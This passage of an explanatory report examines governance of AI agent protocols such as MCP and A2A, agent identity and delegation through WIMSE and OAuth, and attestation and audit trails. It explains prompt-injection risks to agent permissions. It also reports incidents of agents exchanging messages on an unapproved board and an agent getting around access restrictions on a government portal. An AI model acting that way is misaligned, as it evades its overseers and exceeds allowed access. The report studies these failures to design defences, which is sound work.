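MCP's July 2026 version is good evidence that industry-run protocols can move quickly. Model Context Protocol (2026) called it the largest revision since launch. It made the protocol stateless, brought authorization closer to common OAuth practice and introduced a formal policy for retiring old features. *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, reports that cloud companies and tool makers announced support within days. By comparison, DAWN took three months just to get from its BoF to a charter.

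However, companies wanted this change because removing sessions made large MCP services cheaper to run, and developers had asked for it. A security fix that breaks existing software and brings no immediate savings is a harder test, and Anthropic declined to make one in the OX Security case. The July release suggests that one way around this problem is to include security improvements in an update people want for other reasons.

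MCP's leaders can also use the official SDKs to spread safety measures. If the SDKs warned users by default before connecting to an unverified server, the warning would reach a large share of MCP applications as developers updated them. Web browsers did something similar for HTTPS. Mistakes in the SDKs spread just as easily, and the command problem that OX Security reported was in the official ones.

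A small leadership can also become a bottleneck. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* noted that in March 2026 all the core maintainers had to review every proposed change to MCP, whatever its subject. The project planned to let working groups approve more changes themselves. In August, the charter of its new group on agents let the group's leaders reject proposals on their own, but the core maintainers still had to approve changes to the specification.

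None of these benefits requires lifetime appointments. Two lead maintainers could push through a security fix just as fast if they served fixed terms or if the core maintainers could remove them.

### The right to fork

MCP's code is open source, so anyone unhappy with its leaders may copy it and develop a separate version (a fork). Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a fork could compete, because MCP is widely used and most of the companies that might back an alternative already belong to the AAIF.

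They are probably right about small developers. A start-up could easily copy the specification, but its version would be of little use if ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude couldn't connect to it. But OpenAI, Google and Microsoft control products that millions of people use, so if two of them backed a fork, tool makers would have to take it seriously. That possibility gives Anthropic a reason not to run MCP purely for its own benefit, though it protects the other large companies far more than it protects users. A successful fork would also leave two incompatible versions of MCP, the kind of fragmentation a shared protocol is supposed to prevent.

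### Mergers and remaining overlap

The strongest argument for the industry's arrangement is that it has already removed some duplication. ACP and A2A performed the same function in different ways, but ACP has merged into A2A, so developers now need to support only one protocol. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits the AAIF with this, but the merger happened more than three months before the AAIF existed. The Linux Foundation hosted both protocols at the time, and sharing a host may have helped. ACP was also less than six months old, so IBM gave up relatively little by abandoning it.

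A better example from the AAIF's time is MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display charts and forms inside a chat. OpenAI and an independent project already had separate systems for this. OpenAI and Anthropic based a shared version on both and released it in January 2026. Nalley, who chairs the AAIF's board, argues that MCP's move to neutral governance made the collaboration possible.

A2A stayed separate from MCP when it moved to the AAIF, which presents the two protocols as separate layers. Cisco's Agntcy, which partly overlaps with A2A, is still a Linux Foundation project outside the AAIF.

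The boundary between MCP and A2A is also becoming less clear. On 4 August, 13 days before A2A joined, MCP set up the working group on agents. Model Context Protocol's *Agents Charter* covers finding out what an agent can do, delegating work to it and exchanging several messages with it, all of which A2A already does. The group may decide that MCP needs no new features for this. If MCP does add them, developers could again have two ways to hand a task from one agent to another, this time from the same foundation. MCP's core maintainers would decide whether to accept the additions, and its lead maintainers could veto them. One of those lead maintainers also chairs the AAIF's technical committee, to which A2A's developers might take an objection.

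## Agent identity and permission: WIMSE, OAuth and their rivals

MCP and A2A both use OAuth for permission and leave most questions of identity to other standards. A restaurant's booking service, for example, needs to check both an agent's identity and its permission. At the IETF, the WIMSE group works on the identity of running programs, and the OAuth group works on permission.

### What each credential proves

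WIMSE stands for Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments. Its architecture draft, which Potaroo's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* summarizes, defines a workload as a running instance of software that executes for a specific purpose. The group builds on SPIFFE, an older system that many companies use to identify cloud software. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a review of standards for agents, describe how a program gets a SPIFFE credential:

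1. The company that runs the agent registers an identifier, such as spiffe://assistant.example/booking, and the properties of the program entitled to use it. One property might be a fingerprint of the software.
2. When the agent starts, a service on the same machine checks those properties, so another program on the machine cannot simply ask for the agent's credential.
3. If they match, the agent gets a short-lived certificate or token that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key.
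4. The agent uses the key to prove to other programs that the credential belongs to it.

The agent can do this while it sets up an encrypted connection, with each side checking the other's certificate. But many services sit behind a proxy that ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, which doesn't carry the agent's proof, so WIMSE also lets the agent sign the request itself. Either way, the restaurant learns that a program registered by assistant.example sent the request, but not whether any diner wanted a table.

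The agent gets permission through OAuth. The diner's browser opens a page on an authorization server, the program that issues tokens. The diner signs in and approves the request, and the server sends the agent a one-time code. The agent then proves its identity and exchanges the code for an access token. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the token identifies the user in its "sub" field and the agent in its "client_id" field. It usually also names the service that should accept it and the permitted actions, known as its scope. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it, but an OAuth extension ties the token to a key, so a thief would need both.

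Web Bot Auth is for websites whose automated visitors often have no account. The company behind an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. A website can then check which company's key signed a request. The signature doesn't show that the agent is acting for a particular person, or that it has permission to do anything.

Amazon and Meta have had a dispute over this kind of visitor. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a line of text in their requests. Meta's agent, Muse, doesn't send one, and Amazon blocked it from making purchases. Any program can copy the required text. A signature would be much harder to fake, but it might only help Amazon block Muse more reliably. Amazon also objected that Meta had never asked for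 access and that Muse appeared to store customers' login details. Meta replied that it keeps these in secure storage that the model never reads.

WIMSE and Web Bot Auth sign web requests in different ways. At the WIMSE meeting in July 2026, Yaron Sheffer presented the group's signature draft and, when asked, said it was not aligned with Web Bot Auth, according to the IETF notes. Arndt Schwenkschuster said the two groups also shared the problem of finding another organization's keys. An agent that both visits websites and calls cloud services may therefore have to support two IETF signature formats. Neither format was final in July, so the groups could still have aligned them with little work.

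### Combining existing parts

At the IETF's November 2025 meeting in Montreal, several groups were taking different approaches to agent identity, and many new proposals defined their own token formats. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo of AWS recalls concluding that the problem was assembling existing standards, not a lack of them. Lombardo then wrote a draft with Pieter Kasselman of Defakto Security and people from OpenAI, Okta, Ping Identity and Zscaler. The draft explains how to combine SPIFFE, WIMSE, OAuth and the OpenID Foundation's system for sharing security alerts, and defines no new protocol.

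The draft treats an agent as a workload and arranges the parts in layers. Every agent gets exactly one identifier and a credential to prove it. Authentication depends on the credential, and authorization depends on authentication. The remaining layers are monitoring, policy and compliance. Kasselman and colleagues advise against static API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software, because they don't identify who is using them and are hard to replace. They also require that the language model itself never has access to the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection could make the model reveal them.

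Demand for a guide like this is clear. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. At a WIMSE meeting on 3 June, Paul Carleton said that the question of how to authenticate agents comes up in every conversation MCP developers have with large companies. Sheffer supported the draft at the same meeting, but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards", according to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026). Sheffer was unsure whether either WIMSE or OAuth could work alone, and how the two should fit together.

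Others disputed that agents are workloads. Pamela Dingle asked in July whether an agent with only a client ID and a secret counts as one. A program on someone's laptop, for example, may have no cloud system to check it before it gets a credential. The WIMSE group nevertheless adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and a group document had replaced it by 9 September, according to the draft's IETF status page. Adoption gave it more standing than the individual drafts, including Huawei's earlier *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), which also proposed independent identities for agents.

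George Fletcher asked Claude to find and sort recent drafts on agents and delegation for a meeting of the OAuth group on 1 June. It found 32 from the previous six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). Several authors were using the abbreviation AIP for different proposals. Fletcher asked whether the group should set minimum criteria that a draft must meet before review. Rifaat, speaking as chair, wanted to see interest on the mailing list and people willing to deploy the result.

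Most of these proposals extend OAuth, but AAuth would be an alternative to it. Its proponent, Dick Hardt, said in June that OAuth lacked the right foundation for agents and that AAuth already had three deployments, with four more on the way. Kasselman thought both approaches could have a place on different timescales, because companies need help with their existing OAuth systems now and replacing infrastructure can take nearly a decade. That seems right, but extending OAuth first favours OAuth, because every extension that works reduces the incentive to replace it.

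### A booking in three hops

Permission becomes harder to trace when agents create other agents. Suppose the diner's agent, which runs at assistant.example, creates a subagent to make the booking. The subagent contacts the restaurant's booking service, which belongs to another company and has its own authorization server.

The diner asks for "a table for four on Friday, outdoors if possible, with no deposit over $40". The agent has to translate this into a request that an authorization server understands, perhaps permission to create reservations. The diner signs in to a server run by assistant.example and approves the request. The agent gets a token that names the diner, but the token won't include the $40 limit if the server supports only broad permissions.

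The agent could then share its credentials with the subagent. At the July WIMSE meeting, Karthik Rampalli said the drawback is that every request looks as if it came from the original agent. If the subagent books three tables, the credentials don't show which program booked them. In the discussion, Jeff Lombardo asked how agents could share a credential that is bound to a key. Binding makes sharing harder, but a parent agent could still sign requests for its subagents or give them the key.

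A better method is token exchange, an existing OAuth standard. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, applies it to subagents. The subagent presents the agent's token along with evidence of its own identity, and gets a new token that lists both. In simplified form:

```
{ "sub": "diner-4821",
  "client_id": "assistant.example",
  "scope": "reservations.create",
  "act": { "sub": "subagent-77",
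           "act": { "sub": "agent-12" } } }
```

The "act" field names the subagent now acting for the diner and contains an entry for the agent that created it. That entry stays in the chain, so a hijacked agent can't hide by creating subagents to do its work.

The booking service doesn't accept tokens from assistant.example, so the subagent exchanges its token for a signed grant, presents the grant to the restaurant's authorization server, and receives a token for the booking service. This works only if the restaurant's server already trusts the one at assistant.example. That trust is easy to arrange inside a large company. Okta's Cross App Access, described in SC Media's *No more blind trust*, sends such requests through the identity provider that the company's applications already trust, and it is now an official MCP extension. A family restaurant and a diner's chatbot usually share no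 such provider.

Once inside the booking service, the request may pass through several smaller programs. Kasselman and colleagues recommend replacing the access token with a transaction token, which is valid only for this booking and its details. Someone who found the transaction token in a log could not use it to raise the deposit from $40 to $400.

| Hop | What the receiver can check | What may get lost | How permission should narrow |
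|---|---|---|---|
| Diner to agent | The diner signed in and approved | Limits that the server cannot express, such as the maximum deposit | From the diner's whole account to making reservations |
| Agent to subagent | Which agent created the subagent, if both present evidence | The subagent's separate identity, if it borrows credentials | To one reservation at one restaurant |
| Subagent to booking service | A token from the restaurant's own server | Independent proof of the earlier hops, and the exact meaning of the permission | To four people on Friday with a deposit of at most $40 |

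The usual rule is that each hop may reduce the permission but never add to it. The restaurant can enforce this only if it can compare the permissions granted at each hop. Suppose that assistant.example uses "reservations.create" for making bookings, and the restaurant's nearest equivalent, "booking:write", also allows cancellations. Translating the first into the second adds a permission that the diner never gave, even though every token is valid. Otsuka and colleagues identify this lack of a shared vocabulary as one of two obstacles to enforcing the rule. The other is that no widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that every service along the way can verify.

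Fletcher told the WIMSE meeting that permission does not always narrow when a request moves between organizations. For example, the booking service may let its own software read the seating plan, even though the diner had no right to see it and so could not have passed that permission on. A usable format would have to distinguish permissions that came from the diner from those the restaurant added.

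Other proposals would record more about each grant. Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank told a November webinar that a grant should specify, among other things, who gave it, what it allows, how long it lasts and whether the recipient may pass it on, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. The diner could then let the assistant use its own subagents but forbid it to hand the job to another company.

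### One program or one running copy

The OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session at the IETF's 127th meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) recounts a discussion there about whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. OAuth's developers have not always been precise about the difference.

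The difference mattered less when each client was a single application. An agent company may now register one client_id and run thousands of agents under it, one for each user or task. If a prompt injection makes one agent book tables that nobody wants, the restaurant can see only that assistant.example is responsible. It must either block all of the assistant's customers or accept the false bookings.

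McGuinness would keep client_id for the company's platform and give each running agent its own identifier, the number in the "act" field above. The restaurant could then block agent-12 and serve everyone else. But Kasselman and colleagues wrote in July that the client_id field holds the agent's identity. The two drafts are compatible if a platform gives every agent its own client_id, but not if thousands of agents share one. WIMSE had to settle similar wording, and by July it had updated its architecture draft to distinguish a workload from a workload instance.

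An identifier for each copy of an agent is only as reliable as the organization that issues it. McGuinness expects the agent platform to be the issuer in most cases, and requires it to keep each identifier unique and not reassign it to a different agent while the old records still matter. A platform could break that rule to hide a faulty agent. Independent or hardware-based evidence would make this harder.

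The same question arises outside the IETF, in deciding liability. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, points out that AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several instances running on different models. A court deciding who should pay for the false bookings probably needs to know which company ran the agent more than which copy was running. An engineer trying to stop further bookings needs to know which copy was running more than which company ran it.

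### The April 2026 review

Otsuka and colleagues drew on about 80 sources and judged how well each standard or guide supports agent identity. Their ratings for the main ones were:

| Standard or guide | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| WIMSE and SPIFFE | Available | Ready for production, but covers identity only |
| OAuth 2.0 | Partial | No delegation across several hops, and no way to match scopes to an agent's abilities |
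| SAML, an older sign-in standard | Fails | Assumes a person using a browser |
| MCP | Partial | Leaves identity out by design |
| A2A | Partial | Signed agent cards, but gaps in token lifetime, scope and consent |
| OpenID Foundation's agent work | Partial | Relies on asking the user for approval, which cannot keep up with many agents |
| Draft by Kasselman and colleagues | Partial | Combines existing standards, with its security section unfinished |

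Guidance from governments and industry groups, including a NIST concept paper, was mostly rated "directional", meaning it was sound but did not explain how to implement anything.

The gaps are mainly in how agents pass permission on. Authentication is the most mature function. Authorization works in simple cases, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove which person authorized an action three or four hops later. They also criticized MCP because an agent that signs in to a server can get access to every tool on it. If the restaurant's server offered both "make reservation" and "refund deposit", one sign-in might give the agent access to both.

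Some of the ratings need adjusting. WIMSE and SPIFFE share the top rating, but only SPIFFE had a long record of use, and WIMSE's main documents were still unfinished in July. The review also judged the first version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. They had filled in the security section by July, although it mostly refers readers to the security advice for the standards the draft combines. Otsuka and colleagues also credited the draft with "dual-identity credentials" that tie an agent to its owner. This seems to be a mistake, because the draft only combines existing standards and relies on ordinary OAuth tokens to name the user an agent acts for.

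The review names five gaps that current technology does not close:

- proving that an action reflects what the user intended;
- tracing responsibility through repeated delegation;
- detecting that someone has copied or hijacked an agent with valid credentials;
- governing agents that an organization cannot see;
- keeping the cost of all this checking affordable.

Otsuka and colleagues consider these gaps structural and call for foundational research to close them. They also conclude, from a separate comparison of human and AI identity, that identity systems for agents must be designed from first principles. This second conclusion goes too far. They rate SPIFFE highest, although it was not designed for AI agents, and better token formats could close much of the delegation gap. Respondents to the NIST paper were divided on this, but more favoured building on existing standards, according to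 Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). The review's argument about intent is more convincing. If a prompt injection causes the diner's agent to book a different restaurant, every credential remains valid, and neither a new identity system nor a combination of old ones would detect the change.

### Shopping and payments

Online shops and card companies face similar questions and have started their own work. The FIDO Alliance, known for passkeys, which replace passwords, has set up an Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group with leaders from Google, OpenAI, CVS Health, Amazon and Okta. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*, the new group will work with an existing payments group on how users give agents instructions that others can verify, how services check that an agent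 acts for a signed-in user, and how agents buy things within limits the user controls.

FIDO is starting from two company designs. Google is transferring its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which covers delegation and proof that a user authorized a payment. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, developed with Google to work with AP2, which creates a shared record of what the user wanted. In the restaurant case, such a record could show the card company that the diner agreed to a deposit of up to $40.

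Card companies have a particular interest in this evidence. At a FIDO conference in 2026, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that people's legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. A record of the diner's instructions would help a bank determine whether the agent exceeded them, unless the diner had approved an instruction as vague as "book somewhere nice".

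Meta and Sierra's Personal Agent Protocol, announced in October 2026, mainly covers an agent's visit to a business before payment. As The Paypers describes it, the agent starts at the business's website and may begin as a guest, which is enough to ask a restaurant whether a table is free. If it needs the diner's account, the diner signs in and chooses whether the agent may only read information or also change it. The session continues after sign-in, so the agent doesn't have to repeat its questions. The business decides whether the agent uses the business's ordinary web pages, an API or the business's own agent.

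| Effort | What it mainly covers | Starting point | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Agent Protocol | Access to a business for a consumer's agent | OAuth, with MCP as one option | FIDO's work on agents and signed-in users; AP2 if it adds payments |
| Cross App Access | Agents' access to applications at work | OAuth | Little with shopping, but the same cross-company problem |
| FIDO's agent work | Proof of the user's instructions and permission to pay | AP2 and Verifiable Intent | Personal Agent Protocol; x401 |
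| x401 | Proof of who authorized an agent | A protocol from the company Proof | FIDO's work on agent authentication |
| x402 | Payments inside web requests | A protocol from Coinbase, now under the Linux Foundation | AP2, for some payments |

x401 and x402 have similar names, but they come from different organizations and do different jobs. Biometric Update covers x401 in *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* and x402 in *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*.

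The Personal Agent Protocol and Cross App Access can reuse the same OAuth servers, which makes it easier to support both. The Personal Agent Protocol could also work alongside AP2, which would prove that the diner accepted the deposit after the Personal Agent Protocol had given the agent access to the diner's account. The two would become rivals if Meta and Sierra wrote their own payment extension, which is a possible addition to the Personal Agent Protocol. The protocol's backers include Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. None of its announced partners is named as a leader of FIDO's two groups, whose leaders include Google, OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard.

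Small businesses and independent developers may have trouble with any of these schemes. Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict identity checks favour organizations that can afford dedicated staff, and that legitimate agents without approved credentials will move to unofficial routes. For example, a hobbyist's harmless booking agent might not meet a large merchant's requirements. Its owner could then give it an ordinary password, which makes it look like a human visitor and leaves the merchant worse informed than before.

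### The privacy objection

Better identification can also expose the people who use agents. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's request might reveal the whole purpose of the trip to the airline, whereas tracking the traveller's browsing would show only which pages they visited. If the agent used the same identifier with the airline, a hotel and a clinic, those companies could combine their records.

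Flanagan also questions whether a service needs to identify an agent at all. A restaurant can say whether it has a free table on Friday without knowing who is asking. To take a deposit, it needs proof that someone has authorized the payment, but not necessarily the diner's name. Some online shops might still use identification to keep out agents that compare prices and never see an advertisement, because such agents threaten many shops' business model.

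Several remedies already exist. Guest access in the Personal Agent Protocol allows simple questions without a sign-in. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived tokens that work at only one service, and they require exchanges between companies to disclose only what the receiving side needs for its decision. They also suggest opaque tokens, which contain no readable information, so the service that receives one has to query the authorization server to find out what the token permits. This hides details from the restaurant, but it lets the authorization server record every visit the diner's agent makes to a service that runs this check.

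Identifiers for individual agents create a sharper conflict between tracing and privacy. McGuinness requires each identifier to stay the same for as long as the agent runs and to be unique across all the companies the issuer serves. This helps investigators trace a faulty agent, but if someone keeps one assistant running for months, every service receives the same identifier for that person. The issuer could instead give the agent a different identifier at each service and keep a private list linking them. Services couldn't easily combine their records, but investigators could still ask the issuer for the link. Users would have to trust the issuer not to misuse the list, and McGuinness's rules would need to allow more than one identifier per agent.

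Zero-knowledge proofs are a stronger remedy because they would let the diner's agent prove that it has valid permission without revealing whose permission it is. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the checks still leave a pattern, since someone can record when each one happened and which service asked for it. Investigators want to link those events after an incident, but privacy depends on keeping them unlinked. The review found no existing framework that meets both needs.

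### Translating requests into permissions

The main texts set the following subjects aside:

- WIMSE's charter excludes personal identity, the identity of software that is not running, deployment chains and supply-chain management, according to API Evangelist.
- Kasselman and colleagues exclude the format of an organization's policies, the criteria for compliance, and communication within or between the tools an agent uses. They also exclude the process that translates a user's request into permissions.
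- McGuinness excludes authentication between agents, discovery, the meaning of tool permissions and the governance of AI models. The draft also adds no rules for delegation chains that cross from one company's authorization server to another's.

Other groups already cover some of this, such as DAWN for discovery, but each draft starts after a request has been translated into permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect that translation to happen in a planning step before the agent asks for authorization. In practice, a language model will often do the planning, and it may have just read a web page containing hidden instructions. Those instructions could lead the agent to request permission to cancel reservations as well as make them, and the authorization request would still be valid. The diner's only protection would be to notice the extra permission on the approval screen.

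## Attestation and audit: proving what ran and what it did

A valid token lets a restaurant check that an agent had permission to book a table, but it doesn't show which software used the token or what that software did. Two IETF groups already work on such evidence, though neither was set up for AI agents. RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS) covers evidence about a machine's software and hardware, and SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) covers records that nobody can secretly change later. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes combining both with OAuth and WIMSE, so that an investigator could trace an agent's action back to the person who asked for it.

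### Remote attestation

RATS divides the work between an attester, a verifier and a relying party. If the restaurant wanted to know what software was asking for a table, the process could go like this:

1. The machine that runs the diner's agent is the attester. It computes a hash of each program as it loads, and a protected chip signs the hashes with a key that ordinary software cannot read. The signed result is the evidence.
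2. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes of known versions of the software. It also needs an endorsement from the chip's manufacturer to show that the key is genuine.
3. The verifier issues an attestation result, for example that the hardware is genuine and the machine is running version 3.2 of the assistant.
4. The restaurant's booking service is the relying party and decides what to do. It might accept version 3.2 but refuse version 3.1 because of a known flaw.

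The evidence normally includes a fresh random number or another sign of when the machine produced it, so an attacker cannot reuse old evidence. A family restaurant could not keep a list of software hashes, so it makes sense for a specialist to act as verifier. But the restaurant must then trust the specialist and the chip manufacturer. Kühlewind and Birkholz advise anyone worried about a compromised verifier to have the evidence checked again against independent reference values.

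For an AI agent, the hashes could cover its program, settings and model weights. But many agents use a model that runs on another company's computers. Evidence from the agent's machine then covers only the program that contacts the model, and the model's provider would have to supply its own evidence.

Even complete evidence cannot show that the model made a good decision. A matching hash only identifies the program or model that ran. An engineer can read an ordinary booking program and work out what it will do, but nobody can work out from a model's weights how it will respond to every web page. The same model might book the right restaurant on Thursday and then, after reading a page with hidden instructions, the wrong one on Friday, and the attestation results for the two days could be identical.

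Attestation is therefore most useful for the ordinary code around the model. Rosenberg and Jennings wanted such code to handle the diner's confirmation. If the restaurant knows that a particular confirmation program was running, and that it signs a "yes" only after someone taps a button, the restaurant has good reason to believe that someone did. It still can't be sure that the diner was the one who tapped it. An attacker might also take over the program after the machine measured it, and the evidence might not show this.

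### Transparency records

Under SCITT, a company signs a statement, such as a list of the components in a software release, and sends it to a transparency service. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering agents' records in the same way.

These logs commonly use a tree of hashes. If *H* is the hash function and four records have the hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the service computes and signs a single value, the root:

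```
root = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )
```

The receipt for the third record contains *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂). Anyone with the record can compute *h*₃, combine it with those two values and check that the result equals the signed root. Changing one letter of the record would produce a different result. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to a receipt, so a receipt from a log of a million records contains about 20 hashes.

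A receipt proves that a record existed in a certain form when the service registered it, but the record may still be false. If assistant.example, the company behind the diner's agent, registers a false statement that the diner said yes, the receipt only stops the company from changing that statement later. Kühlewind and Birkholz explain that attestation answers "is this record authentic?" and transparency answers "did this record exist as claimed?"

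They also use "attestation" for an agent's signed statement about its own actions, which is much weaker evidence than the hardware process above provides. A restaurant that receives an "attested" record would need to know which kind of attestation it has.

### One trail for a disputed booking

The architecture has four types of record:

- Interaction records cover what users and agents tell each other, including prompts, approvals and refusals.
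- Delegation records show who passed permission to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorization transition records show each change in permission, such as a new approval, a revocation or an expiry.
- Action records cover calls to tools and services, recorded at the point where they take effect.

The user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part of a job. All the records share a trace identifier, and each includes the identifier of the record that led to it. These identifiers travel with the agent's requests, either inside an access token or in an HTTP header. A record can also include a receipt and either a reference to an attestation result or a note that no attestation evidence is available.

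Kühlewind and Birkholz list a restaurant booking among their use cases, because ordinary logs often can't explain an unexpected result. Suppose the restaurant charges the diner $40 for failing to turn up, and the diner denies having made the booking. An investigator who searches for the trace identifier might find these records:

| Record | Who wrote it | Content | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
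| int-1 (interaction) | Diner's app | The diner asks for a table for four on Friday, outdoors if possible | None |
| del-2 (delegation) | Diner's agent | Subagent-77 may search for tables until 6 p.m. | int-1 |
| int-3 (interaction) | Diner's app | The diner approves a table at 8 p.m. with a $40 fee for not turning up | del-2 |
| auth-4 (authorization transition) | Diner's agent | The subagent may now also make one reservation | int-3 |
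| act-5 (action) | Restaurant's booking service | Subagent-77 makes the reservation | auth-4 |

In a simplified version of the draft's format, the last record would look like this:

```
{ "event_id": "act-5", "trace_id": "trace-88",
  "parent_id": "auth-4", "type": "action",
  "actor": "subagent-77",
  "on_behalf_of": "diner-4821",
  "action": "create_reservation",
  "delegation_chain":
    ["diner-4821", "agent-12", "subagent-77"] }
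```

If int-3 is missing, the agent probably booked without approval, and assistant.example should explain why. If int-3 is there but lists a $10 fee, the investigator can look for where the fee changed to $40. If int-3 matches the restaurant's record, the diner's denial looks weak.

The delegation chain in act-5 is only a list of names. The record doesn't include the cryptographic proof of the chain, which is in the OAuth token, so an investigator who later needs that proof will also need a saved copy of the token.

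Int-3 is also the least reliable record, although the dispute depends on it. Kühlewind and Birkholz want users to give their instructions in a form that others can verify, such as a signed grant. But the app that records the diner's words usually belongs to the company that runs the agent, so two of the three supposedly separate sources have the same owner. A signature made on the diner's phone, with a key the company can't use, would be much better evidence.

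According to the draft, an auditor can use the records to determine whether the agent's behaviour matched the user's intent. This is realistic for a limit such as the maximum fee, but harder for a preference such as "outdoors if possible". If the agent chose an indoor table at a better restaurant, the records might show that it had seen an outdoor table elsewhere, but somebody would still have to judge whether the choice was reasonable.

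The records also don't determine who should be liable. The draft charter for the proposed IETF group leaves auditing policies and compliance frameworks to others. Biometric Update reports from FIDO's 2026 conference that existing law on delegation was written for human representatives, and the industry still has to work out what evidence to require and when. In a US poll covered by Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026), 65% of respondents said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud.

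### Operators that keep their own logs

Assistant.example has a stake in what its logs show. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted and say that an agent that records itself cannot give outsiders solid proof of what it did. They propose that a separate auditing service sign the records and register them with a transparency log. But they also allow the agent's host to do the recording, which is simpler to set up, provided that the host registers the records. Their draft is unclear about who writes the records. In one part each participant produces its own, and in another the auditing service compiles them from what it observes.

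The protection depends on how the operator cheats:

| What the operator does | How others might find out | What they might never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a record after registering it | The record no longer matches its receipt | The original text, if the operator deleted every copy |
| Writes a false record | The restaurant's record contradicts it, or attestation reveals that the wrong recording program was running | What happened in exchanges only the operator saw, such as the diner's approval |
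| Leaves a record out | Another record refers to the missing one | Events that nobody else recorded |
| Shows different logs to different auditors | The auditors compare the signed roots | The difference, if they never compare them |

Some companies already sell part of this. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a gateway that sits between agents and their tools and records what it allowed and refused. It puts hashes of its logs in a transparency log, which outside witnesses can check. Traefik's founder, Emile Vauge, says a witness can challenge a rewritten history "even when the operator controls the log and its signing key". That is true of entries the witness has already seen, but a witness can't tell whether an entry was false from the start, and the gateway can't record traffic that bypasses it.

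Sato (2026) promoted a stricter design in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, a mailing-list thread about the architecture. A separate "governance kernel" would generate and sign the records in an attested environment, independently of both the agent and its operator. This would make the records harder to forge or suppress. But the operator could still run another agent outside the kernel, and the restaurant would notice only if it refused requests that came without the kernel's records.

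Recent incidents show how much auditing depends on agents using the expected channels. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated an OpenAI evaluation and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. An audit trail that relied on agents to pass on trace identifiers would probably have missed most of these exchanges. Another OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but the agency responsible did not hear of it until 10 September. An audit trail could have helped the agency reconstruct the access, but only once someone knew to investigate.

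Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not solve three problems: a service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among all the operators, and the alignment of the model behind the agent. Collusion seems unlikely in the restaurant case, because the restaurant and assistant.example each want the other to bear the cost. It is a more serious problem when one company runs the agent, the tools and the auditing service.

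### Complete records and privacy

A complete trail would also reveal a great deal about the diner. Prompts often contain personal or confidential information. A shared trace identifier lets services link their records of the same job, which is the risk Flanagan sees in any identifier an agent reuses. The delegation chain lists everyone who took part earlier, and the links between records show the size and structure of the work. Even a receipt that contains only a hash reveals that something happened at a certain time.

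The draft suggests several ways to limit this:

- Participants could register only a hash of a record and keep the text elsewhere. For a short and predictable record, they should also add a random value before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise guess the text and check the guess.
- They could encrypt the trace identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it.
- They could use a different identifier with each service.
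- When a request leaves a company, the company could replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code and keep the list that explains it.

These measures also make disputes harder to settle. If assistant.example keeps the only list linking the code to the diner, the company whose agent may be at fault controls important evidence. If the log contains only hashes, the company could delete int-3, and the receipt would prove that a record had existed without showing what was in it. Yet the company may have to delete such records to protect the diner's privacy. One solution is for the diner to keep a copy of the record, since the receipt would prove that the copy is genuine.

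The restaurant could also collect less about the diner. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, an identity company, propose graded levels of identification, so that websites can tell honest use from abuse without making every user disclose an identity. For most bookings, the restaurant would need only a pseudonym that stays the same from one visit to the next. It could ask for the diner's name if a dispute reached a bank or a court.

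### The AUDIT proposal

Kühlewind and Birkholz wanted a new IETF working group to develop the architecture, called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). Kühlewind announced the draft on 19 May 2026, three days before the deadline for BoF requests, and asked for quick comments.

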